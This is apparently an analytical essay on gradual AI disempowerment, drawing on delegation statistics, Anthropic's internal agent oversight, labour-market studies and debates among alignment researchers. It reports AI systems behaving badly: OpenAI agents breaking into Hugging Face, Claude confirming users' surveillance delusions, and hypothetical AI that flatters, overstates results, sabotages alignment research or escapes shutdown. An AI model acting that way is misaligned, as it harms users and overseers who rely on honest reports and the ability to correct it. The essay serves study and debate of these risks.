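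Few workers seem to let AI do tasks unsupervised. According to MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, half of the workers at American small businesses use AI, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all workers at these businesses, say they automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

Software engineering is a sensible place to delegate work to AI, because programmers can test code and undo a bad change. If companies regarded AI as a tool, they would probably delegate most where mistakes are easy to find and fix, and that is roughly what they have done so far. It would be more worrying if they were delegating fastest in lending, welfare or the power supply.

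Software already makes some decisions of that kind. Upstart, an American lending platform, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, in most cases without an official examining the evidence. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Since 2018, Google has let AI directly control the cooling in some of its data centres.

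In each of these cases people could take the decision back. Many banks still employ people who can assess a loan, and Google's operators can switch the AI off and run the cooling themselves. Michigan stopped letting its system decide alone, but this took about two years, and the people who had lost money to false accusations could not make the change themselves. The system was primitive by current standards, so a state doesn't need advanced AI to hand over a decision.

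Outsiders often can't tell how much agents do without approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agents, drawing on public information and correspondence with their developers. Most developers shared little about safety, testing or effects on society.

### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published unusually detailed figures about its own work. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared software in May 2026. This figure measures only who wrote the code, so it would be just as high if engineers had specified and checked every line.

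Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each new line of code is as good and concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Eight times the code wouldn't mean eight times the research, because people still do the rest of the job. Suppose a ten-day project takes six days of writing code and four days of deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the project takes 0.75 + 4 = 4.75 days, so it is only about twice as fast. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

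1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, the work that people do has gone from 40% of the project's time to 84%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position has a strong reason to let AI do the checking as well, just as Critch's directors told their automated chief executive to stop consulting them.

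In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

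Anthropic based this estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, which its own models rated. That may be an improvement on asking employees. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of the company's earlier risk reports, partly for its sample size and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, for example, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But records can also mislead, because an engineer might spend an hour thinking about a problem before giving Claude a one-line instruction, and only the instruction would appear on Slack.

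The figures on oversight may matter more than the 26%. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August and made more than a billion decisions that month. That is over a thousand a day for each agent, far too many for people to check. An automated monitor examined every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

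This measure is one of the few that would look different if AI were only a tool, because an ordinary tool wouldn't need another tool to watch it. Using AI to watch AI resembles Christiano's description of people who automate their safeguards because they can't keep up. Anthropic's staff can still switch the agents off, though. Its rival OpenAI showed that such a step is possible when it paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

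### Young workers and wages

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on institutions needing fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations.

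Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the rest, there would have been about 110. The 19% shortfall is the difference between 89 and 110, as a share of 110. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

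*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same team, gives reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the declines in employment. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Fortune reports that economists at Google attributed the original finding to interest rates, but the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

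Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring also show a gap, but they depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

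Employers report little effect on jobs so far. More than 90% of the firms in the four-country survey said that AI had not changed their employment between 2023 and 2025. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only about half that share reported a reduction. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

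Ordinary tools also eliminate jobs, so job losses alone are not evidence of a takeover. But a drop in junior hiring could affect whether people can take decisions back later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which many people gain in junior jobs through practice and from mentors. If firms stop filling those junior jobs, in twenty years they may have too few people who can judge an AI system's work or do it themselves. A firm that foresaw the shortage could keep training juniors, but its competitors could save money by hiring them away once they were trained.

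The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is a more direct test of whether the economy still depends on them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of around 60%, which is a broader measure covering the whole economy. A falling labour share would follow from their argument, but the share had been declining since about 2000, long before companies used language models. It could also fall if AI were only a tool and the gains went to its owners.

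### What people hand over in conversation

Individuals can also let AI decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a council plans to clear a forest. An AI assistant could disempower a resident by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or by pressuring her into caring less about it. It could also draft a letter to the council that doesn't express her view, and she might send it because she is busy.

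The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude itself rated each relevant conversation as having none, mild, moderate or severe potential. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message.

| What AI might distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
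|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that the surveillance was "CONFIRMED". In others, users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written and later said things like "it wasn't me".

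Severe cases are so rare that even a small rate of rating errors could greatly inflate the estimate. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study would also undercount regret, because each transcript covers one conversation and leaves out anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude.

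Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. People therefore seem to give Claude a lot of work in software development and a lot of personal authority in relationships and lifestyle. Giving it that authority could seriously harm individuals, but it gives AI little control over critical resources unless those individuals control some.

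Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the people giving ratings may have changed over that period. For example, as Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about bad code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

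Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' own ratings instead of engagement, the feed became less angry, which seemed promising for social media. Ratings might not help in the same way with an assistant, because people may like being told they are right. Users who showed signs of acting against their values gave lower ratings than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ones, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

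Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. To see whether this encourages disempowering answers, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among as many as 32 answers to each. The rate of disempowering answers didn't change much when the model had more answers to choose from. Training with a preference model doesn't seem to make the problem much worse, but it doesn't fix it either.

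The study does not compare these conversations with ones between people. Friends also take sides in quarrels they know little about, and fortune-tellers also confirm people's beliefs, so some of the conversations in the study would occur even if AI were only a tool. A rise in the rate of such conversations among the same users over several years would be much better evidence that people were giving up their own judgment.

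### Persuasion and lost skills

Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions directly. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The models often shifted opinions by several percentage points, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

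These effects are larger than most of those in the experiments on social media feeds, but the researchers paid people to have the conversations, and a real voter can leave at any time. The models were also arguing for positions the researchers had assigned, so the study shows how much influence AI could give to the people who instruct it. That would be a reason to worry about power concentration even if AI were only a tool.

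AI can also influence what people write without arguing for a position. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and their texts moved towards that side. If officials drafted most of their reports with such a model, its slant could affect policy without anyone asking it for policy advice.

Skill loss bears more directly on whether people could take decisions back from AI. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. When doctors worked without AI, they found a growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop.

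Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Losing that skill would become a problem if the GPS failed, or if its owner began sending drivers where they didn't want to go. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them do some procedures without AI, much as airlines have pilots fly by hand. But it would have to pay for this while the AI was working well, and some patients might reasonably object to having their procedures done without it.

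## Whether gradual takeover is a separate risk if AI is aligned

The main objection to accounts of gradual takeover is that people with faithful AI systems would see one coming and prevent it. For example, a company that can no longer do its own bookkeeping can still ask an AI system whether this is dangerous, and a system that serves the company faithfully will answer honestly and suggest what to do. If a gradual takeover happened anyway, critics argue, either the systems weren't faithful or a few people had used them to gain power over everyone else, and both of those dangers are already familiar.

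### The case that alignment is enough

Ryan Greenblatt made this objection in online discussions with Kulveit and his co-authors. He assumes that developers have solved single-single alignment (getting one AI system to reliably do what one person wants) and that aligned systems cost little more than unaligned ones.

Suppose a company's directors are considering an AI chief executive that nobody could ever remove. They ask their own AI systems what would happen, and learn that they would lose control of the company. Even directors who cared only about their own power would refuse. They wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals, because keeping control is in each director's own interest. Some companies might make the mistake anyway, but the owners of the others would keep their power, and courts could deal with the companies that made it.

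Greenblatt accepts that AI might make every business decision, but he cares about who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Another participant objected that employing people would be too expensive. In that participant's example, one firm spends $10,000 a month on a person and five AI workers, while its rival spends the same amount on ten AI workers, so the first firm goes bankrupt. Greenblatt agreed that most people might lose their jobs, but replied that the rival firm also has human owners, who could support everyone else cheaply. He estimates that feeding all of humanity would cost only about 1% of the world's output today.

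Tom Davidson, who has written about how AI could help small groups seize power, reached a similar conclusion in rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He considers gradual disempowerment a useful lens on misalignment and power concentration, but not an important risk in its own right. Besides arguing that people would still own the capital, he asks how particular people would lose power. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies would have truthful advisers far more capable than any human. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to cooperate, as it did for the petrol stations. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would compete until all of them had lost control.

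He also denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. Adults don't let ten-year-olds make important decisions. Well-aligned AI might see human judgment the way adults see a child's, in which case keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake.

Most people could still be in danger even if AI is aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a fully aligned AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity would give its controllers an unparalleled concentration of power, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much. If the objection is right, much of the danger in the gradual accounts remains, but it should be classified as a risk of power concentration.

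### Whom the systems serve

Kulveit replied that most AI systems will not work for individuals, because companies and governments build and buy AI for their own purposes. He thinks these institutions are less aligned with people than they seem. Suppose everyone has a faithful AI assistant, and somebody sues a large company. The company already has better lawyers, but they are human, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. With AI, the company could spend far more on computing than the person suing it, so its systems would reason better. Its systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while personal assistants would serve millions of people who disagree with one another.

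There is little evidence on how much these advantages would matter. Kulveit's group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. A company that wins every lawsuit still has human owners, so this part of the reply supports a concern about power concentration among humans rather than gradual AI takeover.

Kulveit argues that even the people at the top don't fully control their institutions. A chief executive or prime minister gets status and money, and in return mostly does what the institution requires. His example is the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs for the king around the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. He no longer controls the authority, though it still bears his name.

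A critic answered that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. This precedent looks more like a takeover by force, and the power went to other people.

Davidson asked why a government's AI systems would serve the state against the officials who run it. The officials could change the systems' instructions, and protecting people is one of the state's formal aims. Kulveit thinks both alternatives are bad. If the systems serve the government as a whole, ministers will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to resist. He is probably right that governments would prefer systems that serve the government as a whole. But a minister who approves every proposal may still be able to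 refuse one, and everyone loses control only if nobody is able to refuse.

Aligned AI systems could still gradually take over if people gave them instructions that nobody could later change. For example, the founders of a foundation might permanently instruct an AI system to keep increasing the foundation's wealth. The system would do exactly what they intended, but after they died, nobody could stop it or spend the money. This would be neither ordinary misalignment nor power concentration, and it could be a serious problem if such foundations came to own much of the economy. Greenblatt expects leaders to avoid arrangements like this because they would be giving up their own power. The disagreement is partly about how often powerful people would make that mistake.

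### The price of staying in charge

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that competition would reward people for giving up control. He imagines two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B. Each week, the people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. Krueger expects that to be A, with its people no longer in control.

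Greenblatt would instead have B's people ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible in the long run. An aligned AI could then compete exactly as A's does, while leaving people the final say over the team's resources. He also doubts that the losing team would disappear.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposes that chance gives B a lead or a delay of up to three months, with every value equally likely, so without extra safety work it would win half the time. A month of safety work means that B wins only if its lead was longer than a month, which happens in a third of cases. If the work has an even chance of succeeding, B wins with its people in control

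1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

of the time. Caution has made B three times less likely to win, but Greenblatt would describe what goes wrong as misalignment. A gave power to AI systems that nobody had aligned.

Researchers call the extra resources needed to make AI safe an alignment tax. Greenblatt expects most of this tax to be a one-time loss, while he thinks Krueger expects it to recur. A recurring loss can add up to a much larger one. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. If B loses a tenth of its resources to safety once, its share of the total falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If B loses a tenth every year relative to A, its share falls to 26% after ten years and to 0.5% after fifty.

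Krueger has a plausible reason to expect repeated costs. An aligned system might tell its owner that it could build a successor that would keep the company from going under, but with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might accept. If the company took the same gamble seven times, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. Krueger also expects checking that a system is aligned to be expensive. A careless company could release an aligned system sooner than a careful one, and nobody would know until later that it had been lucky.

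He shows how competition could undo alignment after developers achieve it. But the catastrophe would still come from misaligned systems, so he has given a stronger reason to expect misalignment than to expect a takeover by aligned systems.

Others make the argument from competition without this step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the claim that those who don't put power first may lose influence to those who do, and that this could be catastrophic even with aligned AI. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that ordinary competition would cause a race to the bottom even if each person had a perfectly aligned AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers this the default outcome after people solve alignment. He expects many people to let their AI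 systems act with no owner in control, because this is more efficient. His version doesn't require the systems to disobey, revolt or conspire.

But competition explains much better why people would stop supervising AI than why they would stop owning it. The owners could leave the system unsupervised for a year and then collect the profits.

### Assistants that follow unwise wishes

Greenblatt's argument requires at least some powerful people to ask for advice and act on it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an assistant built to satisfy people's wishes would make them wiser. He calls this a law of conservation of wisdom. Someone may want both to live to a hundred and to keep a comforting belief that will ruin her. An assistant can't satisfy both wishes. If it leaves the belief alone, it still does something she wants, even if she later regrets it.

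People's wishes can also depend on how an assistant describes a choice. If a new factory would bring jobs and pollution, a town may vote for it when the assistant talks mostly about the jobs and against it when the assistant talks mostly about the pollution. Either vote would express what people wanted at the time, so an unhappy result doesn't prove that the assistant was misaligned.

Developers could build assistants that encourage people to think harder about what they want. But then the developers would supply some of the wisdom, because they would have to decide which wishes deserve more weight. Customers might not buy such an assistant, and users would have less control over an assistant that changes their minds on purpose. Byrnes considered several answers to these problems and wasn't sure he believed any of them.

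Kulveit adds that good advice may be useless to someone who can't act on it. He imagines a citizen whose AI politely confirms that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then says it can't help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

A participant sympathetic to Greenblatt answered with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with aligned AI can copy any clever strategy a misaligned AI has for gaining influence. They should therefore roughly keep the share of influence they started with, though those who ignore advice will lose some of theirs. Suppose misaligned AI systems hold 1% of all resources and use all of them to gain influence over the future, while people hold 99% and use only a tenth of theirs for that. The AI systems' share of future influence would be 1/(1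 + 9.9), or about 9%, which is much more than 1% but still leaves people with most of the influence.

This works less well if very few people listen to their AI assistants. If only one person in a hundred did, people's influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold. But those who listened would keep some power, so the outcome would be closer to a concentration of power than to AI taking power from everyone. Byrnes therefore gives good reason to doubt that aligned assistants would make society as a whole sensible, but weaker reason to think that every powerful person would be foolish.

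### AI that accepts correction

Some alignment researchers want to build corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. One of them argues that such AI would solve gradual disempowerment directly, because a corrigible system is an extension of its user, more like artificial legs than a person who carries you around. If all AI systems were extensions of people, giving these systems more work would make people more capable without reducing their influence. He admits that corrigibility is still a concept, far from a technical plan.

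One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly faithful representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation, though he wasn't certain. He thinks the main question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter. Brilliant AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race between two states. But they might instead invent more elaborate threats, and each state might reject a deal because it was too complicated to trust.

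He compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans faithfully represent the monkeys, but others want the land. The monkeys can't take much part in the city's economy, so they slowly get poorer. Even those with savings eventually have to sell the forest and can't afford the rent. The comparison assumes the city already has many independent humans who don't serve the monkeys. The critics ask where independent AI systems would come from.

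In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI that roughly does what its users want and never resists being switched off. He then describes eight ways people could still lose power permanently.

| What happens | Is it a familiar risk? |
|---|---|
| Only a few people can switch the systems off | Power concentration |
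| Somebody later builds AI that seeks power | Misalignment |
| People give up the off switch, for example because they think AI deserves rights or fear that hackers will use it | Neither |
| The law gives AI systems a right to keep running | Neither |
| A culture made mostly by AI turns people or AI systems against shutdown | Partly misalignment |
| Society depends on AI too much to switch it off | Neither |
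| Organisations that use the off switch lose to those that don't | Neither |
| People never manage to agree on a shutdown | Neither |

Several of these paths depend on people having no choice except to leave a system running or switch it off. A corrigible system would also accept new instructions. A country that couldn't survive without its AI-run power grid could tell the AI to train human engineers, without switching it off. The paths therefore show that an off switch is not enough, but they are weaker evidence against corrigibility in general.

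Even if AI is corrigible, people could deliberately give up the off switch. A dictator might prefer an AI successor to his own children, or a company's owners might come to regard switching off its systems as killing them. The systems would be following instructions, but afterwards nobody would have the power to give them different ones. A commenter on *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* makes a similar point about advanced AI in general, arguing that corrigible superintelligence doesn't give people wisdom, and that without wisdom it would probably still kill them, only more slowly.

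### AI that is slightly misaligned

Much of the dispute so far has assumed that AI is fully aligned. Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most distinctive as a risk when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Such a system might flatter its users, overstate its results or neglect work that nobody checks. It would still do most of its work well, so people would have reason to keep using it, and its small faults could add up across a whole economy.

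Davidson doubts that this state would last. Over the years a gradual takeover would require, people could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans. He expects one of the following results.

- The systems are aligned well enough to make some progress. They help build better-aligned systems, which make further progress, until the faults have mostly gone.
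- The systems secretly sabotage the research so that people can't correct them. They are then seeking power, and the problem is ordinary misalignment.
- The systems care only about getting good scores. They don't help much, but they don't hide it either, so people will probably notice and try something else. That might produce aligned AI, or AI that seeks power.

He admits that the middle state could survive the third case. It could also survive if more capable AI created new problems as fast as people solved the old ones. Suppose each generation of AI removes half of the faults in its successor, but the successor's more complicated work introduces five new ones. The number of faults would settle at ten, because each generation would then remove five faults and gain five.

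The research might also be unusually hard to automate. AI learns best from tasks with quick, clear results, but some faults in alignment might take decades to appear. Companies might build systems that are excellent at profitable work but mediocre at studying slow social problems. The little evidence available comes from much weaker AI. The apparent rise in potentially disempowering conversations with Claude up to late 2025 is consistent with a persistent middle state, but AI did far less of Anthropic's research then than in 2026.

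Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. The systems that give people the biggest advantage over their neighbours also put some of their effort into their own aims, which are worthless to humans. Users want to think well of themselves, so some decide that AI has a right to its own projects, and others stop caring what happens in twenty years. Users also prefer assistants that play down the long-term danger. Developers give up research that makes their products look bad, and governments tell voters that they have to keep up with their rivals.

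Cautious people can refuse to take part, but then they start fewer companies and own less each year. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop, and many deny that anything is wrong. The rival blocs also can't easily check each other's AI, because one side's systems would have to inspect the other's training data and code, and the other side fears that those systems would leak its secrets. Eventually, people can stay competitive only by using systems that give them a tiny benefit and keep more than 99% of the proceeds for their own purposes.

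Davidson considers this threat coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change that much only when older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer in such a future. He also thinks power would probably be in fewer hands, which would make agreement easier.

Davidson then asks whether the story could work if developers knew how to align AI perfectly. They might choose not to, because truthful systems could embarrass the companies that sold them and customers might prefer flattery. If a company also deceived itself, even its owners might have no honest AI to warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that every company would go that far. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, which might make it truthful in general, and employees would have strong reasons to keep honest systems for their own use.

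This version is a better candidate for a separate risk than the production web, because people would still not be safe even with a technical solution to alignment. More alignment research wouldn't help much, because customers, companies or governments would still have to want to use the solution.

### Applying the four tests

The table below applies the four tests for whether gradual takeover is a distinct route to catastrophe. The row on aligned AI is part of the test for whether it has a different cause.

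| | Sudden takeover | Power concentration | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI that seeks power | People who use AI to control others | Harm that outpaces repair, then a shock | Competition to replace people in institutions that no longer need them |
| Would aligned AI prevent it? | Largely | No, and it could make it easier | Only partly | Disputed |
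| Warning signs | Deception in tests, attempts to escape | Security forces or AI systems that answer to one person | Failures that spread further and last longer | Institutions that can't work or change course without AI |
| Remedy | Better alignment, monitoring, shutdown | Limits on what any leader can order AI to do | Repairs, backups, stress tests | Limits on delegation and AI ownership, governments that answer to citizens |
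| End state | AI in control, or extinction | A few people in control | Possibly nobody in control | AI-run institutions in control, with people alive or eventually extinct |

The case for treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk is strongest on warning signs and remedies. Tests of AI models wouldn't reveal whether an institution could still work without AI. Greenblatt himself said that most of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose wouldn't help with the threats he finds plausible, which suggests that the remedies are different. Some even conflict, since a law requiring human approval for each decision would do harm if Davidson is right that well-aligned AI should make most of them.

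The test of cause is harder to pass. If alignment is solved, the most detailed scenarios tend to end with a few people in control. In the exceptions, powerful people choose to give up control or refuse to use aligned systems available to them. These choices are possible, but nobody has shown that they are likely everywhere.

Even if gradual disempowerment only led to power concentration, it would be a different route from a coup, because nobody would need to plan it or break the law. Owners could keep their shares while everyone else lost their wages and political influence. Safeguards against coups would do little to prevent that. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* treats deliberate power grabs and gradual disempowerment as separate contributors to power concentration, and says their relative importance is still unclear.

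Whether the end state counts as disempowerment depends on what losing power means. GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. David Manheim, commenting on that definition, pointed out that most citizens of a democracy already can't be sure of getting a particular data centre switched off, even if a majority wants it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that people might govern their own affairs, with plenty of resources, while AI ran a much larger civilisation around them. Many people would consider that a good life, but it would last only as long as the larger civilisation left them alone.

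Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a route through catastrophe from a gradual loss of agency, and note that each can speed up the other. Dependence on AI can weaken a society's protection against disasters, and a disaster can lead people to hand more decisions to AI. People who budget for the two routes separately might therefore miss work that helps against both.

### Stated probabilities

Few people have put numbers on these risks. Davidson guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is only a relative estimate. If those other dangers had a 20% chance, for example, humans losing power despite solved alignment would have about a 2% chance, which would still be a serious risk.

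A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy at about 40%. He estimated a 20% chance that AI systems would scheme against people, and about a 10% chance of a direct takeover after safeguards. His 40% estimate may be compatible with Davidson's view, though it seems to contradict it, because it includes power concentration. If power concentration were ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone, it would account for about 36 of the 40 percentage points.

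Critch's 50% is an estimate of yet another outcome, because he didn't assume that alignment had been solved. All of these figures are personal judgments, and none comes from a model or a record of similar events. They can't be averaged, because each person estimated the chance of a different outcome.

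## Whether people would notice and reverse it in time

Another reason Davidson gives gradual disempowerment a low priority is that people can deal with it later. If an AI system seizes control, or a general uses AI to stage a coup, people may find out too late to resist, so they have to prepare in advance. A gradual process would give them years to study it. They would understand it much better once it had started, and more capable AI could help them respond. Davidson therefore thinks effort today is better spent on the sudden risks.

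Davidson adds that if everybody were losing out badly, they would all have a very strong incentive to fix the problem. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people might want a solution most when they had the least power to get one, because institutions no longer needed them. Measurement also has to start early. If nobody records how many decisions a tax office makes without AI in 2026, nobody in 2036 will be able to tell how much has changed. Davidson's argument is therefore a better reason to postpone expensive remedies than to postpone measurement.

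### Public resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would stay passive for so long. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their accounts, feedback only makes things worse, whereas new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. He describes several social mechanisms that could change that course.

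People respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. If workers blame AI for layoffs, they may turn against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision. Such beliefs can produce organised movements. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing radicals who have lost work or independence to AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, partly to get protection from AI.

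Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has more control over companies. A country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible, and would still have trained staff to help any that wanted to follow. But if Critch is right about competition, that country might fall behind.

Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes could help AI spread. An early choice can become hard to reverse, as happened with the width of Britain's railway tracks. People who grow attached to AI companions may defend them, although others may resent machines that limit their freedom. Jedlička uses these mechanisms to argue that the future could develop in many ways, which is a weaker claim than that people would keep control.

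Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines kept spreading. Jedlička accepts that the revolts' direct effects were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that automated police would make a revolt easier for a government to suppress.

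People could react suddenly even to a gradual takeover. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to surpass people. The break might happen before any such AI exists. Events could follow the gradual scenarios for years until unrest broke out without apparent warning.

An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why such outbreaks are hard to predict. A hundred people stand in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All of them end up rioting. Now suppose the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead. Nobody joins the first rioter, although the two crowds would have looked almost identical in a survey. A calm public would therefore be weak evidence that people had accepted AI. An uprising would also not necessarily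 return control to the public, since a failed revolt can strengthen the system it opposed.

### Why people might respond too late

Governments can act quickly after an obvious disaster. The US Congress created a federal agency for airport security about ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A gradual takeover might never produce such an obvious event. Each change would have possible causes other than AI, as the fall in hiring of young workers does, and would usually benefit whoever made it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American institute RAND, says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that losing the ability to shape decisions could feel like a convenience or a relief.

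People could also lose the knowledge they would need to reverse the change. In a model from MIT, people with access to AI make less effort to learn for themselves. Their learning adds to a stock of knowledge that everyone shares, so when they learn less, that stock shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still leave society better off, but very accurate AI can leave it worse off, and there can be a tipping point. If the model is right, improving the AI's answers won't solve this problem and could make it worse.

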